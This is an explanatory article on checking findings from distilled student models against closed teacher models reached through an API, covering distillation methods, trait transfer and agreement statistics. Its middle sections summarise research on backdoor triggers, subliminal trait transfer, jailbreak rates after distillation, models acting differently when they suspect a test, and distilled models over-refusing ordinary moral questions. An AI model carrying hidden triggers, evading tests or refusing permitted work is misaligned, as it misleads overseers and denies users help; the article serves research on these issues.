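# Checking Findings from Distilled Models Against the Teacher Through an API

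## What is a distilled proxy, and why must its findings be checked?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large one's ability, but researchers use it too. Many of the most capable language models are closed, which means that anyone with an account can send them text and get text back through an application programming interface (API), but only the company that built them can inspect their internals. Researchers can inspect a student trained on a closed model's text, retrain it and sample from it as much as their hardware allows. A student studied as a stand-in for its teacher is a distilled proxy, and researchers hope that what they find in it also holds for the teacher.

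Every student is already a working language model before distillation. This earlier version is called the starting model, and it is often an open model from the Qwen or Llama families. Much of the trouble with distilled proxies arises because a student's behaviour can come from its starting model as easily as from its teacher.

### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. Suppose that a teacher has written "The best season to visit is" and that its probabilities for the next word are 0.6 for "spring", 0.3 for "autumn" and 0.1 for "winter". In logit distillation the student receives all three numbers. Its training loss at that position, with p for the student's own probabilities, is

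−[0.6 log p(spring) + 0.3 log p(autumn) + 0.1 log p(winter)]

and this loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this kind of matching to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015.

Sequence distillation (Kim and Rush, 2016) uses only the teacher's text. If the teacher drew "autumn", the loss is −log p(autumn), and the student gets no information that "spring" was twice as likely. Over many draws, this loss averages out to the one computed from the teacher's full probabilities, which is why *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sampled sequences as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But real data sets can have few repeated draws for each prompt. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation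 of Large Language Models*, collected 200,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, one per prompt. A habit that appears in one response out of 10,000 would appear in such a set about twenty times.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text instead of the teacher. The teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose, and training makes a token more likely where the teacher's probability for it is higher than the student's and less likely where it is lower. Thinking Machines compares learning from the teacher's own text to watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is closer to having a strong player grade every move the novice makes. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write. Both models must also split text into tokens in the same way, as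 *Miles v0.1* (2026), the technical report of a training framework, points out.

Most of this is impossible with a closed teacher. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, call sequence distillation the de facto standard for teachers behind an API. Some methods also use the student's own writing in training without needing the teacher's probabilities. Chi and colleagues train a second model to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and reward the student for responses that this model scores highly. Chen and colleagues use a method that takes less compute. They collect the student's answer to each prompt once, before training, and then train the student to prefer the teacher's answer over its own earlier one. In both methods, the student receives only text from the teacher.

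### What an API gives and what it withholds

Sampled text is the only output a researcher can count on getting from an API. Some APIs also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms and only for the few most likely tokens at each position, which is too little for on-policy distillation in its usual form. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long superseded, that returns probabilities for tokens the user chooses.

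The strongest models may not return even the short list. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Support can also vary within a model family. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families from its experiments, stating that neither exposes log-probabilities, yet a developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports getting some from GPT-5.1. It is worth sending a test request before designing a study that depends on log-probabilities.

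Some companies have also let customers fine-tune a few of their closed models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries the copy without seeing its weights (the numbers set by training). This is about as close as an outsider can get to studying how a closed model responds to training. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. The choice of models was also narrow, with a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* counting only variants of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

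The company keeps everything else private, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a text), the training data and the checkpoints saved during training. It also withholds any hidden instructions and filters around the model, which can distort a comparison. Companies also retire models. OpenAI's API stopped serving GPT-5's chat model on 23 July 2026, so nobody can now use that API to check Chi and colleagues' students against their teacher.

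Most tools for studying a model's internals need access that the API doesn't provide. As a result, according to Chlenski and colleagues, laboratories study their own models in private, while academic groups study small open models and hope the results generalise. Using a distilled proxy is meant to make that more likely, because the proxy is an open model that has at least learned from the model in question.

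Researchers can train such a student themselves, or they can download a released model whose makers used the teacher's text. Downloading is easier, but the model's training history is less clear. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that the makers of released models use the teacher's text mainly in an early stage of fine-tuning, with perhaps a million prompts, followed by a long process of further data generation, filtering and reinforcement learning. A behaviour in the finished model may come from any of those stages. Lambert is describing the field as an observer and doesn't measure how much each stage contributes, but his account is a good reason to prefer a student with a known training history.

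### The argument from student to teacher

A study of a distilled proxy makes a claim about the teacher by way of a short argument:

1. The student shows X.
2. The student tracks the teacher in the respects that matter for X.
3. So the teacher shows X.

Ordinary experimental care is enough to establish the first premise, since the student is on the researcher's own machine. The second premise is specific to studies of a proxy. It requires the student to match the teacher on X, but not to be as capable or to match it everywhere. A student that is much worse at mathematics may still refuse medical questions much as its teacher does. However, sharing the teacher's tone and layout doesn't ensure that a student has similar refusal habits. The second premise therefore needs separate evidence for each X, or at least for each family of closely related findings.

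The fact that a student learned from its teacher and now scores about as well can be weak evidence that the two behave alike, though it is the most common substitute for a direct check. Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, grade responses to 500 held-out chat prompts. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. The open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 *before any distillation*, 50.6 after sequence distillation and 52.1 after their own method, so it was within two points of the teacher before it had seen any of the distillation data. On a different set of prompts, called Dolly, sequence distillation lowered its score from 49.1 to 48.2, further from the teacher's 49.8. These scores are average grades for quality, and two models can earn the same grade with very different answers. The scores are still a reason to test the starting model alongside the student in every check,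 because distillation can't have caused a resemblance that was already there.

The student can also inherit behaviour from its starting model. Chen and colleagues assume that many of the starting model's systematic faults, such as long-winded answers, invented facts and verbal tics, persist in weaker form throughout training. They offer this as the intuition behind their method, not as a measured result. If it is right, a researcher who finds invented facts in a student may be seeing a fault left over from Qwen. Training can also create a behaviour that neither the teacher nor the starting model had. Nor does the absence of a behaviour in the student show that the teacher lacks it, since the student may have failed to learn it.

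Two models can also give similar answers but respond differently when part of the prompt is deleted. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they measured how well one model's confidence in "yes" over "no" predicted the other's. The median r² (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) was 0.718. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion shifted the two models' confidence. The median r² fell to 0.451, and to 0.168 when they deleted single words instead. Repeated measurements showed that noise would still allow an r² of 0.913 or higher for sentences, so noise does not explain that drop.

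Much of the original agreement, and part of the gap, came from models getting the same questions right. When the team looked only at questions whose correct answer is yes, the medians were 0.498 for confidence and 0.428 for the effect of deletions. The team did not set out to compare students with their teachers, and a student may well match its teacher more closely than these models matched each other. Still, anyone who wants to claim that a teacher relies on the same part of a prompt as its student needs to measure that, because matching final answers don't establish it.

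### Five kinds of finding

Which respects matter depends on what kind of thing X is. The table sorts findings into five kinds, using examples from an invented study of a model that gives a correct answer and then drops it when the user objects.

| Kind of finding | Example from the student | What a direct test on the teacher takes |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour exists | The student drops a correct answer at least once | One clear case in sampled text |
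| A behaviour has a certain rate | It does so on 30% of 500 questions | Samples on those questions and a way to label them |
| A change of prompt shifts the rate | The rate rises to 45% when the user claims to be a professor | Samples with and without the claim |
| A training intervention has an effect | Fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogues in which the assistant stands firm cuts the rate to 5% | Fine-tuning access |
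| An internal mechanism produces the behaviour | Removing one pattern from the student's activations stops the behaviour | Weights and activations |

The claim that a behaviour exists is the easiest kind to confirm but is hard to refute. One sighting in the teacher confirms it, whereas a thousand samples without a sighting only show that the behaviour is rare on those prompts. Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are sufficient for existence proofs. They allow evaluation and comparison of closed models "only in principle", provided researchers can deal with unannounced version changes and the hidden parts of the system, and they rule out using closed models to study internal mechanisms.

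A rate and a shift in that rate can part company. Suppose that the teacher drops its answer on 10% of the questions, and on 15% when the user claims to be a professor. The student's 30% is then badly wrong as a figure for the teacher, but the finding that the claim makes the behaviour half as common again holds up. Many studies care mainly about the shift, and for them a student with the wrong overall rate can still be a usable proxy. (Whether the result counts as a success depends on how the researchers stated it beforehand. In percentage points, the rise is fifteen for the student and five for the teacher.)

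The main reason to want a proxy is to study training effects and mechanisms, which are also the findings an outsider can least often test on the teacher. An outsider would need fine-tuning access to train the closed model on the 1,000 dialogues, and its weights to look for the pattern in its activations. Matching behaviour doesn't show that the teacher shares the proxy's mechanism, because two models can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

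Researchers with only API access to the teacher can run three checks. To measure behavioural agreement, they give the student and teacher the same prompts and count how often the responses are alike. In an attribution check, they train a classifier to identify which model wrote a text, then measure how often it attributes the student's answers to the teacher. In replication by sampling, they repeat the study's key comparison on the teacher with fresh samples.

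Behavioural agreement and attribution are evidence about the second premise of the argument. Replication tests the conclusion, and where it succeeds, that finding no longer depends on the second premise. The student is still useful, because it lets researchers try thousands of prompts at little cost before paying for a few hundred samples from the teacher. Replication can settle whether a behaviour exists, how often it occurs and how prompts affect it. Claims about training or mechanism usually have to rest on the second premise, and sampling can only test their predictions about the teacher's text.

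## What does a student inherit from its teacher, and what does it lose?

Knowing which traits tend to survive distillation helps when checking a student against its teacher. Researchers have studied this by giving a teacher a known trait, training students on its output and testing whether they have the trait too. Most of these studies used open teachers, because the usual design needs two versions of one teacher that differ in a single trait, and outsiders can rarely make those from a closed model. The traits were also artificial, so for both reasons the results are only a rough guide to what a student inherits from a closed model.

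### A disposition that passes through science questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people, and the other learned to avoid it. Tang and Yen then tested both on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation has to choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. A model's harm-avoidance rate is the share of ManagerBench scenarios in which it takes the safer option.

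Next, the two versions and the unmodified model answered the same science and reasoning questions, from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version answered correctly. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen then trained separate copies of three small open models on each teacher's answers and tested the students on ManagerBench. The table shows harm-avoidance rates for the Qwen3-32B teachers and two of the three student models (the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures).

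| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (the teacher itself) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students reproduced most of the gap between their teachers, although they had trained only on correct answers to ordinary questions. The third student model, Ministral-8B, showed the same ordering. Granite is the most relevant case for studying a closed model, because its developer and starting model both differ from the teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B also has a different starting model, but it is an earlier product of the teacher's developer.

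The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. The two modified Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart, so students had a large difference to inherit. Ministral-8B students kept the full ordering with smaller gaps, Qwen2.5-7B students kept only the ordering between the two modified teachers, and Granite students hardly differed. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, so nobody can predict whether a given closed teacher will behave more like the Qwen teacher or the Mistral teacher.

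Tang and Yen also ran HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, and found that a student's teacher did not consistently predict how often the student complied. They conclude that distillation passes on the targeted disposition more reliably than safety behaviour in general. But the teachers barely differed on these benchmarks (the two Qwen versions complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench requests), so there was almost no difference for the students to inherit.

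The unmodified Qwen teacher complied with 4.5% of HarmBench requests, its Granite student with 9.0% and its Qwen2.5-7B student with 21.0%. On harm avoidance, however, both students came within six points of the teacher. A researcher who had checked only harm avoidance would have trusted the Qwen2.5-7B student and overestimated the teacher's compliance with harmful requests more than fourfold.

### What carries the disposition

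To find where the disposition was in the answers, Tang and Yen gave both modified teachers each answer up to a certain point and recorded which token each teacher rated most probable next. A divergence token is one that the teacher that wrote the answer predicted and the other teacher did not. About 2% of tokens were divergence tokens, often in unremarkable words. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other teacher's.

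Tang and Yen then retrained the students with those positions left out of the loss. The gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions gave gaps of 27.1 and 26.1, so having less training text does not explain the drop. Divergence tokens therefore account for a disproportionate part of the disposition, but not all of it, since the remaining gaps were statistically significant. A person reading the training data would be unlikely to notice any of this. An outsider can't run the test on a closed teacher either, because it requires next-token predictions from two versions of the model.

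Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the effect. Tang and Yen used each of the three small models, still undistilled, to rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained students on the rewritten text. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than students of the harm-accepting one. But the choice of rewriter also affected the students. When trained on the unmodified teacher's answers, a Qwen2.5-7B student became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than its starting model if Ministral-8B had rewritten them, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding if Granite had. If the makers of a released student used another model to clean up the teacher's text, some of the student's behaviour may come from that other model.

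Released models usually go through more training after distillation, which can move a student further from its teacher. Tang and Yen found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, raised harm avoidance from 44.7% to 72.5% in the Granite student of the unmodified teacher, and from 28.1% to 65.5% in the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The gap between the two students shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 percentage points, and both rates moved far from those of their teachers. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data had the opposite effect, cutting harm avoidance to below 8% in every student they tried. The two Qwen2.5-7B students scored 3.1% and 3.5%, so they no longer reflected the difference between their teachers.

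### Broad traits and conditional traits

The disposition in Tang and Yen's study affected ordinary answers slightly but widely. Other traits appear only under a particular condition. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained one group of teachers on questions from a benchmark, which improved their scores on it. They gave a second group a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. These teachers answered normally unless the prompt contained the trigger, in which case they refused at least 98.5% of the time.

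The team distilled both groups into Qwen and Gemma students in four ways, combining two kinds of training material with two kinds of teacher output. The material was either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions from the Dolly set, with 3,000 examples of each. The student received either the teacher's sampled text (sequence distillation) or its token probabilities (logit distillation). The table shows the average change from the starting model, in percentage points. GPQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests, and the last row uses the trigger that transferred best.

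| Property | Numbers, sampled text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, sampled text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GPQA | +3.17 | +1.90 | +4.81 | +4.81 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | +2.35 | +1.92 | +3.16 | +2.50 |
| Refusal when the trigger is present | +0.37 | +4.25 | +0.37 | +56.75 |

On average, benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels, but the gains are small and most come from a single training run. The GPQA test has 198 questions, so a gain of 3.17 points is about six more correct answers. Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.54 points on GPQA from number sequences written by a benchmark-trained teacher, but it also gained 2.02 points from those of an ordinary teacher, which had never trained on the benchmark. The evidence for this student is stronger on ARC-Challenge, where number sequences from the ordinary teacher lowered its score by 2.56 points and those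 from the benchmark-trained teacher raised it by 6.31. Gemma students barely changed on ARC-Challenge, possibly because the larger one already scored 89%.

Even where knowledge did pass, the students got only a fraction of it. Training on the benchmark raised the Qwen3-1.7B teacher's GPQA score from 24.2% to 56.6%. A student that started from the same model and trained on the teacher's sampled Dolly answers reached 27.3%, a gain about a tenth as large as the teacher's.

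The backdoor hardly passed through sampled text. Across all triggers, students trained on that text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.2% their starting models refused. Under logit distillation on Dolly, the Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% and the smaller Qwen student 19.0%. Students that acquired the refusals seldom used the teacher's exact sentence, so a search for it found nothing, and the team had to use a judge model to detect refusals worded differently.

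Some arithmetic makes the contrast less surprising. Suppose that a teacher refuses whenever three particular words occur together, and that no distillation prompt contains all three. The sampled text will then contain no triggered refusals, however many prompts there are. Suppose also that each word alone raises the probability of a refusal from 0.01% to 0.1%. Even if all of 3,000 prompts contained such a word, the sampled text would include only about three refusals. In logit distillation, the student receives the raised probability every time the word occurs. The trigger that transferred best consisted of common words ("name", "difference" and "many"), which fits this explanation. Mansurov and colleagues propose a version of it but did not test it separately.

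A broad trait doesn't depend on rare events in this way. If it changes the preferred token at 2% of positions, as in Tang and Yen's study, a 300-token answer contains about six such positions, and 10,000 answers contain about 60,000. Each position affects the student only slightly, but the effects add up when they push in the same direction.

Students of closed models usually learn from sampled text, so conditional traits are the ones they are most likely to miss. Many findings about safety are conditional. A model may behave differently when the prompt suggests that it is undergoing a test, or when it has been working on a long task with tools, and a student trained on short chat answers has had few or no examples of either. Anyone who finds a behaviour missing from a student should look at the distillation prompts to see whether they ever created the relevant condition. Researchers who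 train their own student can add prompts that do. (They will then also have the teacher's own answers under that condition, and can count how often the behaviour occurs without any student.)

### Subliminal learning and the shared starting model

Subliminal learning, first demonstrated by Cloud and colleagues, is the transfer of a trait from teacher to student through output that has nothing to do with the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers train or instruct a model to favour owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any completion that contains words and train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked to choose an animal, the copy then names the owl more often than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked in Cloud and colleagues' experiments only when teacher and student had the same starting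 model or closely matched ones.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse why the starting model matters, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by d. The student then learns to match some output of the teacher on an unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that records how sensitive that output is to each weight. To a first approximation, the teacher's output differs from the student's by Jd, and one training step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

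ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the direction in which the teacher moved, whatever the input. Li and colleagues show that, in the same approximation, the step also cannot worsen the student's predictions on the teacher's original task. If the student starts from different weights, the two outputs differ for reasons unrelated to d, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers a single small step. Li and colleagues argue that part of the effect persists over longer training, but they did not test language models.

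A closed teacher's starting model is normally also private, so an outsider's student almost never meets this condition. Some transfer can still occur, as it did in Tang and Yen's Granite students. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), preferences for particular animals and plants also passed between model families, though more weakly and less consistently than within one family. The effect grew with the amount of data. The name a teacher gives itself passed from Qwen to Gemma more strongly than these preferences did. Even ordinary text from one model can shift another's behaviour, so these experiments compared every student with one trained on text from an unmodified teacher.

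How the student is trained may also matter. Vo and colleagues cite work by Nief and colleagues in which subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when training updated all of the student's weights.

### What repeated distillation does to a trait

A student can be more than one step away from the model of interest if its makers trained it on text from another student. Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait persists over ten such steps. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose the owl and had them write number sequences. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The first models mentioned the owl in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and to 21.1% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned the owl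 in 300 answers.

Most of the loss therefore came at the first step, and what remained faded slowly. The figures cover three chains, two of which the team picked because their teachers produced a lot of usable data, so a typical chain might do worse. All generations also shared a starting model, which is the most favourable case.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, had a larger effect. All the training had used Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues left it empty, none of the tenth-generation students mentioned the owl in any answer. But the trait was still present in their activations, which were shifted in the direction that separated the owl-loving teachers from the original model. When the team added a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model's activations, again with an empty system prompt, that model named the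 owl in 18.9% of answers.

With a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the students mentioned the owl in 3 of 180 answers. A researcher who tests a student for a trait should therefore include the system prompt used in its distillation, because under a different one the student may appear to lack a trait it learned.

### What distilled models lose

All of these studies looked for a trait that the experimenters had put into the teacher, but distillation can also damage behaviour that no one meant to change. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that work on distillation relies on a "retention assumption", the belief that a student that matches its teacher's score also has the abilities that made the teacher reliable. Wang's list of possible losses includes well-calibrated confidence, knowing when not to answer, resistance to attack, the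 boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and variety of output. He presents these as things to check, since not every student loses all of them. One study he cites, of distilled code models, found differences in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed.

Some of the best evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests, and it includes a case with a closed teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students trained on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them harder to jailbreak (to trick into answering harmful requests). Jailbreak prompts worked on the teacher 3.1% of the time and on the starting model, Gemma-2-2B, 5.0% of the time. After distillation they worked on the Gemma student 21.6% of the time, and repeated training runs gave an average of 19.7%. The other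 students also became less safe. The Gemma student's rate was far higher than both the teacher's and the starting model's, so the weakness came from the training itself. A researcher who had only the student might well have attributed it to o1-mini.

How much a student loses also depends on its starting model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares models before and after training on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a large open model. One type of attack, which adds a suffix to a harmful prompt, succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after it. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B became more resistant to this attack, and two other Qwen models barely changed. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that the safety gap between teacher and student does not simply follow the teacher's size or ability.

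Results on other aspects of trustworthiness are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with instruction-tuned models of the same families. On neutral prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped responses 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. They refused 32.0% of ordinary moral questions, against 0.5%, and were less accurate on them. When asked about events after their training data ended, they declined to answer 8.2% of the time, against 24.5%, so they guessed more often. Their toxicity scores were similar to those of the instruction-tuned models, and they disclosed private data less often when examples in the prompt encouraged it (49.7% of cases, against 96.5%).

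These figures do not show how much the students differ from their teachers, because Kini and colleagues did not measure the teachers. A rise in stereotyping could come from the teacher's text or from the training process. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) lists truthfulness and ethical judgement among the qualities that distillation can damage, but it also reports results only for students, before and after a repair.

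Students can also lose variety even when they keep all of the teacher's types of action. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, with SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from records of Claude fixing software. The student used every type of action that Claude used but concentrated on fewer of them. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its choices, was 0.41 bits lower. An action that is uncommon in the teacher could easily be even rarer in such a student.

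### Reading a student beside its starting model

Researchers can get a first idea of what to expect from the teacher by running the same test on the student and its starting model and comparing the results.

| Starting model | Student | What this suggests about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks X | Shows X | The teacher may show X, but training may also have created it, as with the jailbreaks in the o1-mini study |
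| Shows X | Shows X | Very little, since X may be left over from the starting model |
| Shows X | Lacks X | The teacher may lack X, but training may also have damaged it, as it often does with refusals |
| Lacks X | Lacks X | Very little if X is conditional, and weak evidence against X if it is broad |

For a behaviour with a rate, "shows" and "lacks" become "more" and "less", and the same reasoning applies to the change that distillation made.

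The first row is the most promising for a study of a proxy, and a second student can make it more convincing. Researchers can train another copy of the starting model on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts, using the same settings. If only the first student shows X, then training on another model's text is not enough by itself to produce X, and something about the first teacher's answers is responsible. Tang and Yen make comparisons of this kind, as do Mansurov and colleagues when they use a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. With closed teachers, this requires a second set of API samples. The comparison can't establish how often the teacher itself shows X, because a student can move towards its teacher's rate and still end up far from it.

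## How is agreement measured on behavioural evaluations?

To measure behavioural agreement, researchers send the same prompts to the student and the teacher and label each response, for example as a refusal or an answer. They usually report one average per model, but equal averages don't show that two models behave alike. Suppose the student and the teacher each refuse 50 of 100 medical questions. They may have refused the same 50, or the student may have refused the 50 that the teacher answered.

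Item-level agreement is the share of prompts (or items) on which both models give the same answer or show the same behaviour. It is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. Matching averages are enough for a researcher who only wants the teacher's overall refusal rate on those 100 questions, but finding out which questions the teacher refuses requires item-level agreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

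Accurate models agree on many items because each item has one right answer. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of items, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though the second is no more a copy of the third than the first is.

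The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, does this with the formula

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same overall rates. If the student refuses a share s of the prompts and the teacher a share t, then C = st + (1 − s)(1 − t). A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

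Error consistency applies the same formula to the labels "right" and "wrong". According to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Geirhos and colleagues designed it to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is

C = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Take two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly.

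| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 87 | 3 |
| Student wrong | 3 | 7 |

The teacher and student are both right or both wrong on 94 questions. By chance they would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. The right-hand column is more intuitive, since it shows that the student also fails on seven of the ten questions the teacher gets wrong. An unrelated model with the same accuracy would fail on about one of them. If both models were right only half of the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 94% agreement would give an error consistency of 0.88.

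Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, even when the models chose different ones. Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects this for multiple-choice questions. It keeps the formula for kappa but changes both of its ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

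A = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o. Chance agreement becomes

C = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The last factor assumes that an independent model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Where an API returns no probabilities, researchers can assign 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the rest, or use the share of repeated samples that chose each option.

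Suppose the questions above have four options and the two models chose the same wrong answer on four of the seven questions they both missed. Observed agreement is then 0.91, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, and CAPA is 0.52. Cohen's kappa is the more natural choice for a label with a fixed meaning, such as "refusal". It suits multiple-choice answers less well because the order of the options is arbitrary, so a model's overall rate of choosing "B" means little.

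Wrong options are also rarely equally tempting. If most models choose the same wrong answer to a question, two models sharing that answer is little evidence that they are related. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore use other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. In the example, that is 4 cases out of 13, or 0.31. The expected value is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is (0.01 / 0.19), multiplied by the chance that two wrong answers from other models match. If the chance of a match is one half, the expected value is 0.026 and the corrected agreement is 0.29.

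Depending on the measure, agreement on the same 100 questions is 94%, 0.67, 0.52 or 0.29. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the researcher names the measure. Goel and colleagues recommend also publishing each model's answer to each item, which lets readers compute the other measures.

Zero corrected agreement is also too low a standard for most pairs of language models. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that average corrected agreement was about 0.14 both for the pairs whose free-form answers were closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. So a student and a teacher can agree beyond chance without either having learned from the other.

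### The teacher's agreement with itself

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a teacher can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the teacher shows a behaviour with probability 0.8 on some prompt. Two independent samples both show the behaviour with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both lack it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree only 68% of the time. A student that copied the teacher perfectly on this prompt would also agree with it 68% of the time.

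Researchers can measure a teacher's self-agreement by sampling it twice on every prompt and counting the matches. If the teacher always responds the same way on 60 of 100 prompts and shows the behaviour with probability 0.8 on the other 40, its self-agreement is 0.60 + 0.40 × (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 87%. A student that agrees with this teacher 85% of the time matches it about as often as a faithful copy would. If the teacher's self-agreement were 99%, the same student score would be 14 percentage points too low.

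Kappa also has a ceiling, which can be low. Suppose the teacher shows the behaviour with probability 0.8 on every prompt. A perfect copy agrees with it 68% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Kappa measures whether the same prompts tend to bring out the behaviour in both models, and here every prompt is equally likely to do so. A low kappa between student and teacher is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher has also computed kappa between two sets of the teacher's own samples.

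The ceiling only holds for students that vary as the teacher does. On a prompt where the teacher shows the behaviour 80% of the time, a student that *always* shows it will agree with 80% of the teacher's samples, 12 points more than a perfect copy would. Counting matches between single samples can therefore give an overconfident student a higher score than a faithful one.

### Comparing rates per prompt

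This problem disappears if researchers take several samples from each model on every prompt and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Let t be the teacher's true rate on a prompt and s the student's. Write A(T,T) for the probability that two independent teacher samples agree, A(S,S) for the same probability in the student, and A(S,T) for agreement between a student sample and a teacher sample. A little algebra gives

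(t − s)² = ½[A(T,T) + A(S,S)] − A(S,T)

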